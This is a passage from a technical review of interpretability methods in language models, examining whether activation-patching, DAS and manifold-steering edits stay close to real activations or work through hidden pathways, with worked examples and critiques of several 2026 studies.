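A four-state circuit can show that a mean-difference edit can work through a silent unit, but not how often this happens in real models. Liu and Chen tested this in four unmodified language models, from GPT-2 small to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Their tasks included choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, and "he" or "she" to fit a noun such as "king". They multiplied the mean difference by random factors of up to five, which made many of the edits much stronger than the one above.

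For each successful edit, they ran the model again while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If this reduced the margin between the two answers by more than a typical prompt's entire margin, they counted the edit as relying on out-of-range activity. In the small circuit, the same limits would hold unit 3 at zero, which would turn the edited B1 state back into B but leave the edited B2 state as A.

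The share of such edits was at most 0.2% for any model and task, and zero for full-component swaps. This is good evidence that mean-difference edits on simple grammatical tasks don't usually depend on pushing single neurons out of range, but the method is known to miss some false successes. In other runs, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in the models. The same criterion caught 80% to 94% of the resulting false successes when the pathway was visible in individual neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was new.

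Copying h₂ from A2 into B2 is an example of such a combination. Units 1 and 2 are at 0.25 and 0.5, the highest value that each has on a real input, so the limits don't change them. But no real input produces both values at once. In this case, unit 2 alone would have been enough for the answer A. In a larger network, the answer could depend on the combination.

### Projecting onto the convex hull

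Grant and colleagues propose repairing the circuit by moving the edited state to the nearest point in the *convex hull* of class A, the set of all weighted averages of real A states. With only two A states, the hull is the line segment between them, which consists of the points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0) for t from 0 to 1.

They report that after this projection, unit 3 no longer changes and the answer no longer becomes A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from off-manifold activity and not from a genuine mechanism.

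The calculation is right, but it doesn't support the inference. The edited B1 state projects to the midpoint of the segment, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where units 1, 2 and 3 are all silent, with units 1 and 2 exactly at their thresholds. The midpoint is the average A state, but the network classifies it as B. Any intervention whose result projects to this point will therefore appear to fail, whatever mechanism it used.

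Unit 3 never activates in the edited B2 state, but that state projects to the same midpoint and also loses the answer A. Both edited states are 0.5 from the hull, so distance doesn't distinguish them either. The unedited B1 and B2 states also project to the midpoint, so the result after projection is the same with or without the edit, and we can't use it to tell how the edit worked.

The midpoint is the only state on the segment that the network doesn't classify as A. Unit 1 is active when t > 0.5, and unit 2 is active when t < 0.5. If unit 2 had a threshold of 0.49 instead of 0.5, all four real states would keep their classes, but the midpoint would have a score of 0.01 and both projected edits would count as successes. The outcome of the test therefore depends on a difference in threshold that doesn't change the class of any real input.

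This is partly due to the particular numbers, but the problem is also more general. Class A consists of two separate cases that the network recognises by different units, so an average of the two may not resemble either. Projecting onto the convex hull assumes that such averages belong to the class, which may not be true.

An appendix to the paper describes a more elaborate test. The researcher projects the edited state onto a flat approximation of the nearby real states of the intended class, then adds the part that the projection removed to a range of real states. If no output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, the researcher counts the divergence as harmless. Grant and colleagues warn that the procedure is approximate and can fail.

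In the circuit, the removed part is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for the edited B1 state and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the edited B2 state. Suppose we add each of them to the four real states:

- If the output is the score, B1's removed part changes it by up to 0.5 and B2's by up to 0.25. A tolerance of, say, 0.3 separates the two edits as intended, while a tolerance of 0.1 flags both.
- If the output is the class, the verdicts are the wrong way round. B1's removed part changes no answers. It does activate unit 3 in A1 and A2, but those are class A already. B2's removed part turns the real B2 state into A, so the test flags the edit that never used the silent unit.

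Holding unit 3 at zero is a simpler test and separates the two edits without needing a tolerance. It works here because the hidden pathway is a single known unit. The paper also recommends auditing which ReLU units an intervention activates, and this would find unit 3 too. The audit finds nothing when h₁ is copied into B2, because only unit 1 is active, as it is for A1.

### An effect that appears only in some contexts

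So far the edited B1 state at least gives the intended answer. In a second example, Grant and colleagues extend the circuit so that this answer depends on something else in the input. They add a fourth hidden unit, which is always zero by itself but receives a context value c from elsewhere in the network. A final layer then computes one output for each of three classes:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
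- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network chooses the class with the highest output, and the first one listed if there is a tie.

For the edited B1 state, the outputs are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C. The tie goes to A, so at c = 0 the edit looks successful. When c is above 0.75, the answer is C. The paper calls this a *dormant behavioural change*, because a researcher who tested the edit only at low values of c would miss it.

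When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the edited state gives the answer C and no real state does. The real B states and A1 switch to C only when c exceeds 1.25, and A2 only when it exceeds 1.5. The paper says that c would not naturally cause this answer below 1, and gives a range half as wide, from 0.75 to 1. But at c = 1, output C has only reached zero, while output B is always 0.25.

The edited B2 state has no such range. Its hidden units match those of A1 exactly, even though the activation one layer earlier was unreal, so the final layer produces the same output for both at every value of c.

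Copied values can have a dormant effect too. After h₁ is copied from A1 into B2, output A is 0.75, and the circuit answers C only when c exceeds 1.75. When c is between 1.5 and 1.75, the circuit answers C in all four real states but still answers A in the patched state. This swap therefore makes B2 switch too late, whereas the mean-difference edit makes B1 switch too early.

Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the nullspace, but they accept that nobody can test every context. Inspecting the hidden units can reduce some of that work. Unit 3 is already active in the edited B1 state at c = 0, long before the answer changes. The swap into B2 is also detectable at c = 0, but only in the size of unit 1's activity, which a check for newly active units would miss.

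## How far common interventions move activations, and what happens when the distance is reduced

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models away from real ones. One of these methods copies real values. The researchers then trained DAS to keep its patched states closer to real ones, and in a language model they could do so without losing accuracy.

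### Three methods and one measure

The first method is a mean-difference edit, which Feng and Steinhardt used to study how a language model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", the model must pair the cup with blue. Changing an item's activations by the average difference between two positions in such a list should make the model treat the item as if it held the other position.

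For the second method, Grant and colleagues pass activations through a pretrained sparse autoencoder and replace them with the reconstructions, without changing any feature. The third method is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They apply it to Alpaca, the seven-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues used in an earlier study.

*Earth mover's distance* (EMD) compares two sets of points by the least average movement needed to turn one set into the other. If the real activations are at 0 and 2 on a line and the altered ones are at 1 and 3, matching 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 takes an average movement of 1. The other matching takes an average of 2, so the EMD is 1. For sets of long vectors, Grant and colleagues use a fast approximation called the Sinkhorn loss.

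Two samples of real activations also have an EMD above zero, because they don't contain the same points. This distance is large when activations have many dimensions. The residual stream in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions. If each coordinate were an independent standard normal number, two activations would typically be about 90 apart. Shifting one of them by 10 in a random direction would raise the distance only to about 91.

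The researchers therefore compare each result with a baseline computed only from real activations. Each altered activation has a real counterpart that the intervention should reproduce, and the baseline is the EMD between these counterparts and a reference sample of real activations. For the mean-difference edit, the counterpart is the activation of an item that really holds the other position. For the autoencoder, it is the input activation, and for DAS, it is a real activation with the variable values that the swap should produce. The counterparts have the same mix of situations as the altered activations, so a perfect intervention would score no worse than the baseline.

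All three methods produced distances above their baselines. Grant and colleagues show these distances in a bar chart without stating the values, and conclude only that divergence is present. They add that the divergence doesn't make the methods invalid or their findings wrong.

They also plot the activations along the two directions in which the combined set varies most. A gap in such a plot shows divergence, but activations that overlap there could still differ along thousands of other directions. For the mean-difference plot, they chose layer 10 because it had the lowest EMD, though they note that EMD did not necessarily match their visual impression of the divergence.

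An appendix adds measures of individual activations, such as the distance to the nearest real activation, the distance from a flat surface fitted to the activation's real neighbours, and an estimate of how densely real activations fill the area around it. These usefully supplement EMD, which compares whole sets. A set of patched states could have a high EMD because it covers the real region unevenly, even if each state were realistic.

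### Why the bars can't be ranked

It is tempting to read the chart as a contest between copied and constructed values, but the three experiments differ in too many ways.

| | Mean-difference edit | Sparse autoencoder | Boundless DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values written in | Constructed | Constructed | Copied from a real input |
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Alpaca 7B |
| Layer | Average over all layers | Layer 25 | The layer used in the earlier study |
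| Sample | 100 contexts at 4 token positions | 2,000 activations | 1,000 activations |
| Intended change | The position an item holds | None | The value of a hypothesised variable |

EMD depends on the length of the vectors, and residual stream activations tend to grow as layers add to them. The same relative error therefore produces a larger distance at layer 25 than in an early layer. The autoencoder result also covers only reconstruction error, not the effect of changing a feature.

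A fair ranking would need the same model, layer, base prompts and intended change, with each edit just strong enough to produce the same effect on the output. The chart does show that, in this experiment, patched states were farther from real activations than real activations are from one another, even though the copied values came from a real input.

### Which divergence matters, and for which claim

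Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it doesn't affect the claim the experiment is meant to support. They call it *pernicious* if it undermines the claim by activating a hidden pathway or causing a dormant behavioural change.

Changes in the nullspace of the next weight matrix are the simplest harmless case. The paper extends this idea to everything that happens after a layer. If f stands for all the remaining computation, the *behavioural nullspace* of an activation h contains every change v for which

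f(h + v) = f(h)

Despite the name, this set need not be a flat subspace. A ReLU unit with a threshold of 0.5 and an input of zero still outputs zero if its input rises by 0.3, but not if it rises by 0.6. Whether a change belongs to the set can therefore depend on its size and on the starting activation. It can also depend on the context, which is why Grant and colleagues think the full set is hard to determine in practice.

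Their other harmless case involves a change that later layers do read. Suppose a network has two variables, a and b, that rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of b. One real input has a = 10 and b = 2, and another has a = 1 and b = 0.2. Copying b from the second into the first gives a = 10 with b = 0.2, which never occurs on real inputs. The network behaves as before because b is still positive. The patched state lacks joint realism, but this doesn't undermine the claim that these are the two variables the network uses. However, we can call the case harmless only if we already know that just the sign of b matters, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar network may be running the experiment to find that out.

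The paper doesn't give a complete list of harmless divergences, and it argues that any such list would depend on the claim being made. For example, a hidden pathway in a factual-recall edit is harmless to the claim that the edit changes the answer but pernicious to the claim that the layer stored the fact. A researcher may even change activations in the nullspace on purpose, to test whether the direction really has no effect.

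This makes the categories hard to use for screening interventions. A researcher has to say what the experiment is for before classifying a divergence as harmless or pernicious, which isn't necessary for measuring distance. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for classifying divergences, and they regard any divergence outside the nullspace as potentially pernicious.

### Where this differs from the 2024 reply

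Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues. Both papers treat the activations that real inputs produce as the reference for explaining a network, and both continue to use DAS. They also accept that representations may vary in directions that later layers ignore, and neither takes such variation as a sign of a faulty experiment.

Wu and colleagues maintain that interchange interventions stay among real activations. Grant and colleagues disagree, and they support their view with a proof about exhaustive swapping and a measurement of divergence in Boundless DAS. They measured this divergence in the setting of the earlier Alpaca study, whose high IIA the reply had cited as an example of a successful search. High IIA and measurable divergence therefore occur in the same line of experiments.

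The papers also differ over what a newly activated pathway means. Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Grant and colleagues count such a pathway as a form of divergence and warn that it can undermine claims about natural mechanisms. These positions are compatible if "latent structure" means something the network could do and "natural mechanism" means what it does on real inputs. Even then, a successful swap doesn't by itself show which a researcher has found.

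### Training the swap to produce a real state

Grant and colleagues add the *counterfactual latent* (CL) loss, from earlier work by Grant, to the usual DAS loss on outputs. The CL loss penalises the patched state's distance from a target activation, which is the average of real activations with the variable values that state is supposed to have.

In the three-number addition task, for example, swapping the intermediate sum from 5 + 1 + 7 into 2 + 3 + 4 should give a state with X + Y = 6 and Z = 4. Real prompts such as 5 + 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 + 4 have these values, so the average of their activations could serve as the target.

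If ĥ is the patched state and h_CL the target, the loss is

L_CL = ½ |ĥ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises the distance between the two vectors, and the second penalises differences in their direction. Training minimises ε L_CL + L_DAS, where L_DAS is the loss on outputs and ε sets the weight of the new loss, L_CL.

On Alpaca, the hypothesised variables take continuous values, and few prompts in the dataset had the exact combination a given swap required, so the researchers generated a suitable prompt for each swap. At small ε, IIA stayed level or perhaps rose slightly, while EMD fell.

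Some of the divergence in ordinary Boundless DAS was therefore avoidable. Several sets of directions can reach the same IIA, and a search based only on outputs won't necessarily find the one whose patched states are most realistic. The experiment measured how far the states had moved, not which later computations had responded, so it doesn't show that the original directions worked through a hidden pathway.

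The loss can also be used to compare two interventions in the three-neuron linear network that different measures of distance rank differently. This calculation is not in the paper. For base 1 and source 5, the target is (5, 0, 5), the only real state that represents 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is 4 away from the target. Intervening on the disputed direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is about 4.9 away. Distance from the line of real states gave the opposite order, because the nearest real state could represent any number, not just 5.

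But swapping along the line itself gives the lowest loss, and this swap replaces the whole state with the source's, so it doesn't show where in the state the variable is encoded. A hypothesis with a single variable always has this problem, because the source already has every value the patched state needs. With two or more variables, the target generally differs from the source, so copying the whole source state no longer produces the target.

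### Equal accuracy at different distances

For a more controlled test, Grant and colleagues constructed artificial activations of 18 numbers. Two of the numbers carry features. One is close to −1 or 1, the other is close to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the ten combinations are ten classes. The remaining 16 numbers are noise. A small network learned to identify the class. (The paper gives the noise on the two features a standard deviation of 0.1 and a covariance of 0.2, which can't be right, because with those standard deviations the covariance can't exceed 0.01.)

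Here they modified the loss to apply only along the directions that represent the hypothesised variables, and used it without any loss on outputs.

| Training objective | EMD along the two features | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

One distance is more than four times the other, but the accuracies are almost identical, so IIA would not have revealed the difference. A search that did not use the network's answers still found directions that control them almost perfectly.

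The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers kept the solution with the best IIA from each output-trained search but the one with the best EMD from each CL search, which favours the CL loss on this comparison. Also, the appendix defines EMD with ordinary distances, but the software setting it reports, p = 2 in GeomLoss, uses half the squared distance. If the same setting produced these figures, the CL loss reduced the typical distance by about half, not by three-quarters.

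To test whether a smaller distance is useful in practice, the researchers divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one. They trained a separate classifier on each group, learned directions on one, and tested them on the other. Directions learned with the CL loss transferred better than those learned with the loss on outputs. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence during training predicted lower IIA on the other group, with a coefficient of −0.34 and an R² of 0.73.

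The coefficient means that an increase of 0.1 in EMD was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA. At that rate, the difference between EMDs of 0.032 and 0.007 corresponds to less than one point. The 30 runs came from three kinds of training (outputs only, CL loss only, and both), so distance and training objective varied together. Some of the correlation may be due to the objective affecting IIA in ways other than through distance. The regression's errors are strongly skewed towards low accuracy, which suggests that a few poor runs greatly influence the result.

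A more basic difficulty is that the target depends on the hypothesis being tested. The researcher selects real activations by the variable values that the hypothesis assigns to them, so the hypothesis also determines what counts as realistic. If it groups together inputs that the network processes differently, the average of their activations may resemble none of them. If two variables never vary independently on real inputs, as with a city and its country, there is no target for a swap that changes one without the other.

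Grant and colleagues describe the loss as a first step, and its modified form has so far been applied only to simple artificial tasks. The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they caution that a shorter distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In their ReLU circuit, for example, adding the mean difference to the two B states and copying h₁ into them from A1 give exactly the same EMD from the real A states (about 0.87, using ordinary distances), but only the mean-difference edit activates the silent unit.

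### A warning threshold in software

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents an open-source library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. One module adds a divergence check to activation patching, and Nadaf cites Grant and colleagues as the basis for it.

For each component, the module estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of activations on ordinary inputs. It then calculates the *Mahalanobis distance* of the patched activation a:

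D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

D is an activation's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. By default, the module flags any activation with D above 2.

In one dimension, that threshold would flag about 5% of normally distributed values. But D² adds up one squared deviation for each dimension, so its average equals the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a threshold of 2 flags about 95% of normally distributed values. Nadaf's experiments use reward models with 4,096 dimensions, where a typical real activation has a D of about 64 and nearly all lie between 62 and 66. If the software follows the formula as printed, it will flag practically every real activation, including those copied from one input to another. Real inputs almost never produce activations close enough to the mean to pass, but mean replacement does.

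Dividing D by the square root of the dimension isn't enough to fix this if the threshold stays at 2, because an activation would then be flagged only if D reached 128. It would be better to set lower and upper thresholds using the distances of real activations held out from estimating μ and Σ. Inverting Σ also requires more than 4,096 examples or some form of regularisation.

Even a correctly scaled check would reveal little about most of the library's own swaps. These swaps copy the whole output of an attention or MLP layer from another response, and the module compares the copied output with that same layer's usual outputs. It therefore tests componentwise realism, which copying already provides, and would miss a mismatch between the copied output and the rest of the residual stream.

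The module then labels a flagged activation harmless if patching it changes the reward by less than 10% of the original difference between the two responses, and pernicious otherwise. This is much cruder than the distinction Grant and colleagues draw. An effect through the network's normal pathway can easily exceed 10%, and a dormant behavioural change may have no effect until the context changes. If nearly every activation is flagged, the label depends only on effect size, and the components that matter most to the reward will look the least trustworthy. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation and reports no results from it.

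### DAS as an "on-manifold" tool

Other researchers assume that DAS solves the problem. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how language models keep apart the values an object has in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. It describes DAS as an on-manifold way to control which value the model reports, unlike interventions built by hand.

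In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along a random direction produced the intended colour in 58.3% of cases, and so did swapping along the mean difference between the contexts. One direction learned by DAS raised this to 88.3%, and a learned four-dimensional subspace raised it to 100%. All of these swaps copy values from a real prompt and differ only in the direction or subspace they replace. The learned directions are more effective, as DAS trains them to be, but success rates don't measure distance from real activations.

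Steele and colleagues have better evidence that the subspace isn't fitted to only one kind of sentence. Subspaces trained on one type of context, such as hypotheticals, also work on others, such as beliefs and past events. Transfer averages between 0.71 and 0.89 across three models, on a scale where 0 is the success of a random subspace and 1 is the success on the original type. However, a pathway that real prompts leave inactive could transfer equally well if later layers responded to it the same way each time.

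Measuring the earth mover's distance from each of the learned and mean-difference swaps to a shared natural baseline would directly test the on-manifold label. Both swaps use the same model, layer and prompts, so their distances could also be ranked, unlike those of the three methods that Grant and colleagues measured.

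## Synthetic edits that follow the shape of real activations

To make a patched state resemble real ones, a researcher can work out what shape the real activations form, pick a point on that shape, and write its values into the network instead of copying activations from another input. The edit is synthetic because no input needs to have produced those values. But the values are consistent with one another, which swapping only some coordinates can't guarantee.

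As a simple example with made-up positions, suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Copying April's first coordinate into January gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month. Copying the second coordinate instead gives (1, 1), well outside the circle. The midpoint of the straight line from January to April is (0.5, 0.5), inside the circle. The midpoint of the arc is about (0.71, 0.71), on the circle between February and March. This last point is the most realistic of the four, even though neither of its coordinates comes from a real input.

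A swap that covers the whole plane of the circle works equally well, because copying both coordinates would give April. Constructed values are more useful for moving gradually between real states, or for reaching a state that no available source input produces.

### Fitting a curve and moving along it

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They construct edits that stay on an estimate of the data manifold. Atticus Geiger, a co-author, also co-wrote the 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, which argued that explaining a network means studying variation along that manifold.

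The model answers simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers edit the residual stream at the last token after layer 28, near the top of the network. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the activations for all the task's prompts and find the 64 directions along which they vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA).
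2. Average the activations of prompts that share an answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months it closes into a loop, and for letters and ages it stays open.
4. Choose a point on the curve and write its 64 values into a prompt's activation, leaving the rest of the activation alone.

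The comparison method moves along the straight line between two of the averages, as a mean-difference edit does. For each pair of answers, the researchers test 50 points along each route on 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability tends to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle all unrelated tokens combined are sometimes more probable than any single day.

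To measure how natural the outputs are, the researchers fit a second curve, this time to the model's ordinary output probabilities. They average these probabilities for each answer, with one extra category for all unrelated tokens, and fit the curve to their square roots. The distance between an output p and a point q on this curve is

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Adding up the distances to the nearest natural output along a route gives its *energy*, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

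| Task | Prompts | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curve's energy is lower than the straight line's by a factor of 2.8. Each energy is a sum over 50 points, from which we can work out the overlap Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ) between a typical point's output and the nearest natural output, where 1 means identical. On weekdays, this overlap is about 0.98 for the straight line and 0.99 for the curve. On ages, it is about 0.76 and 0.90. The straight line's outputs are much less natural on ages than on weekdays, although the energy ratios are similar.

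The two methods also differ in how much they replace. The straight-line edit overwrites the whole residual vector, while the curve edit overwrites only 64 components. This difference can't explain the curve edit's advantage on the weekday and letter tasks, because their datasets are so small. The 49 weekday activations can vary in at most 48 directions around their average, so 64 components capture all the variation, and the rest of the vector is the same for every prompt. The same is true of the 48 letter prompts. Replacing 64 components in these tasks is therefore equivalent to replacing the whole vector, and the advantage must come from the shape of the route. For months and ages, the shape of the route, the number of components replaced, or both could explain the advantage.

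A synthetic edit, like a swap of the residual stream at a single token, leaves the rest of the state as the base prompt produced it. For example, an edit may write in "Friday" at the last token after a question whose answer is Tuesday.

### Surfaces, and a video model

Many experiments need to change one variable while keeping another fixed, which a curve doesn't allow because it has only one coordinate. Wurgaft and colleagues test edits along two coordinates using prompts of 2,048 words. Each prompt follows a random walk on a hidden 5 × 5 grid whose squares are arbitrary nouns. The model learns which nouns are neighbours from the order of the words, and its activations form a curved sheet that resembles the grid. Moving along one coordinate of a sheet fitted to these activations changes the model's horizontal position on the grid and largely preserves the vertical one. The straight-line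 edit again makes the position jump. Wurgaft and colleagues report similar results for a 9 × 9 cylinder.

They also train a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car climbs out of a valley. Edits along the fitted curve move the predicted car smoothly up the hill, while edits along the straight line blur it. These decoded frames are better evidence than the numerical comparison. The "output distribution" over positions is calculated from the distances between the activation and reference points on the activation curve, so some agreement between the activation curve and the output curve is built in.

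### Starting from the outputs

If natural activations lead to natural outputs, activations that produce natural outputs might also be natural. Wurgaft and colleagues choose a route along the output curve and search for activations that make the model produce those outputs. The search starts with the straight line between the two averages and adjusts a smooth path within the first 32 PCA components. It doesn't use the fitted activation curve.

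The resulting paths bend towards that curve. The researchers measure how closely a path follows the curve with an R² that equals 1 if every point of the path lies on it. For weekdays, months and letters, R² is between 0.75 and 0.78 for the bent paths and between 0.23 and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it is 0.47 for the bent path and 0.24 for the straight line.

This is good evidence that the curve's shape matters to the outputs, but constraints on the search helped it find that shape. The search could move only along directions in which real activations vary a lot, and the comparison ignores any deviation outside the few directions that the fitted curve uses. On every task except weekdays, the researchers also penalised vectors whose length differed too much from the endpoints' lengths, to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut". The need for this penalty suggests that unusually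 long vectors can produce much the same outputs. If so, searching for natural outputs isn't enough on its own to recover natural activations.

### Natural for which inputs?

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, show what can go wrong when activations are edited along a straight line, using a task where the correct output is known exactly. They give Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely match that distribution. They then take activations from lists with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, and try to shift the predicted mean to 500 without changing the spread.

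One edit adds half the difference between the average activations for means 700 and 300. The predictions reach a mean of 500, but their spread is much too large. Another edit moves along a spline fitted to activations for intermediate means, which keeps the predictions close to the intended distribution. The two edits would have seemed equally successful if only the mean had been measured.

In a variant, Sarfati and colleagues train linear classifiers to recognise each mean and construct a route from the classifiers' directions. This route also preserves the spread, but only between means of about 300 and 500. The researchers acknowledge that all these experiments use numerical prompts.

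The straight-line edit leaves the family of distributions with standard deviation 100, but it may still stay within the region real inputs reach. The same study maps activations for lists with mean 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200, so the model ordinarily predicts some wide distributions centred on 500. It also predicts a wide distribution when a list suddenly switches from mean 300 to mean 700. The predicted mean adjusts quickly, but the spread takes about 300 tokens to return to normal. A state that looks unnatural against one fitted curve might therefore be ordinary for a different kind of prompt. Testing this would require comparing the edited activations with those from lists that have a wide spread or a changing mean.

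Wurgaft and colleagues also test Llama 3.1 70B on weekday arithmetic with larger sums, up to 20 days ahead. The model becomes less certain, and each range of sums forms its own circle of activations, with the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. If a curve were fitted only to easy questions, the activations for hard ones would count as off-manifold.

The fitting method matters too. No prompt in the weekday task has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so the spline alone determines what counts as a natural activation there. The output curve has the same gap, so the energy compares constructed states with a partly constructed standard. The spline has much less to fill in for ages, which have 91 averages, than for weekdays, which have seven. The averages that anchor both curves may also not resemble what any single prompt produces. The same risk applies to the targets of the counterfactual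 latent loss and to projection onto a convex hull.

### A learned geometry without labelled prompts

Fitting these curves requires knowing each prompt's answer and, in most of the tasks, the order of the answers. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train a second network, an encoder, so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the difference between the model's outputs for them. The method still needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but no prompt labels. An edit then follows the shortest path between two activations, where a path's length is how much the encoding changes along it.

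Oozeer and colleagues use the same four tasks and the same kind of energy, though their values aren't on a comparable scale to the earlier ones.

| Energy | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
| Fitted spline | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| Learned path | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |

The learned path produces much more natural outputs on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. The spline was clearly better than the straight line in the original study, but here it is barely better on two tasks and slightly worse on the others.

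This isn't a clean failure to replicate, because both the straight line and the spline replaced only 64 components, which no longer capture all the variation across this study's 21 phrasings of each weekday question. The rest of the activation can therefore retain the original answer. On weekdays, the most likely next word was a day at only 4% of the points on the straight line and 5% on the spline. We learn little about the two routes by comparing the naturalness of edits that hardly control the answer. On letters, however, about 80% of the points gave a letter, and the spline's advantage was still only about 11%.

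The learned path's good results have a similar problem, because this method replaces the entire activation and so differs from the other two in both the route and the amount replaced. Every encoder restricted to 64 components behaved just like the straight line, including those trained on output differences. Replacing the whole vector may therefore explain much of the improvement. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge the unequal comparison and propose the missing control, a straight line and a spline through the full activation space.

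In the weekday experiment, they also used the language model's last layers to calculate directly the geometry that the encoder approximates. The paths found with the two methods differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints, which they take as evidence that the encoder is accurate. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

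The learned path is also a poor guide to realism in activation space, because its length measures change in the output. Crossing a region that no real activation reaches adds little length if the output hardly changes along the way.

### Moving an edited state back towards real ones

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) model the distribution of activations directly, without a list of concepts or answers. They collect one billion residual-stream activations from a middle layer of a language model as it processes web text. They then use these activations to train a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps.

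To correct a synthetic edit, they first rescale the edited activation so that each coordinate has a typical variance of 1. They then mix it half and half with random noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides details of the edit, and the model replaces them with values typical of real activations. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the intended change.

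There is good evidence that the generative model has learned much of the distribution of real activations. Luo and colleagues use the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations. For Llama 8B, activations generated from pure noise are 5.93 from real ones. Sparse autoencoder reconstructions are farther away, at 6.91, even though they start from real activations. Two samples of real activations are only 2.60 apart, so the generated activations can still be distinguished from real ones by this measure.

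A second test replaces real activations with versions that the diffusion model has noised and restored. This raises the language model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The correction was also tested on edits for 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features, with another language model rating the resulting text. At the same fluency, text from corrected edits expressed the feature more strongly than text from uncorrected ones. Luo and colleagues found the same for edits meant to bring out three personality traits.

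The diffusion model processes one token's activation at a time, from one layer. It can make that activation typical of web text in general, but it cannot check whether the activation fits the other tokens in the prompt. An activation typical of text about Rome would pass as realistic even if the surrounding sentence was about the Eiffel Tower. Full-component swaps have the same limitation.

### What natural outputs can show about the mechanism

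The output depends entirely on the state that the later layers receive. If a real input produces that whole state, including the activations at earlier tokens, the same input also produces the resulting output. An output unlike any real one therefore shows that no real input produces the whole state. A natural output doesn't show that the state is real, because many states can lead to the same output.

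In the small ReLU circuit from Grant and colleagues, for example, the mean-difference edit that worked only through a silent unit produced a state with exactly the same score as a real class A state. Any naturalness measure based on that score would rate the edit as perfect.

Edits along a fitted curve are less prone to this problem because they constrain the activation as well as the output. But the weekday experiments check only the outputs of the edited runs, and they intervene so late that few layers remain in which a hidden pathway could operate. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the answer. They leave edits to intermediate variables, such as a partial sum in an addition problem, to future work. Interchange interventions often target such variables, and a synthetic value for one would have to be compatible with many more later computations.

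None of these studies reports a direct comparison between its edits and interchange interventions. The evidence that following the curve helps comes from comparisons with other synthetic edits, mostly ones that follow straight lines. For weekdays, comparing the two methods at the endpoints might show little, because writing in the average activation for Friday is close to copying the activation from a prompt whose answer is Friday. A comparison on the grid would be more informative, because a swap there would combine the horizontal position from one real prompt with the vertical position from another. On a curved sheet, that combination could easily lie off the surface that the fitted edit follows.

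## Proposed standards of realism, tested on the cases

Whether an edit along a fitted curve is more realistic than a swap of real values depends on the standard, and researchers have used or suggested at least six.

To compare the standards, we need cases where we already know the right verdict. In the small hand-built networks, we can work it out from the weights. Adding the mean difference to state B1 in the ReLU circuit changes the class only through a unit that no real input activates, so a good standard should reject that edit as evidence of the circuit's normal mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the verdict depends on evidence about the surrounding components. A good standard should accept the residual direction, because it connects the heads that write name position with the heads that read it. It should reject the direction in the layer 8 MLP, because an MLP with random weights contains one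 that works at least as well. This comparison favours the last of the six standards, because that standard relies on the same kind of evidence.

### Copying only values that have occurred
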